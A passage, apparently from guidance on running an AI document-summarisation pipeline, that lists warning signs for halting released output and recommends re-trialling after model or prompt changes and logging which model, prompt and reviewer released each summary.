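- an audit that finds more errors than the release limits assumed,
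- a correct answer to a planted case,
- a sudden change in the share of accepted or unreadable reviews, or
- one serious error in a category that the company had treated as safe.

The loop should go back to the silent trial whenever the model or prompt changes. If the company has no outside measure, the loop shouldn't release output if a mistake in it would have serious consequences.

Errors already in the database remain after the pipeline is switched off, so the log has to record which model, prompt and reviewer released each summary. Staff can then find every output since the last clean audit and start with those where a missed deadline would do the most harm.
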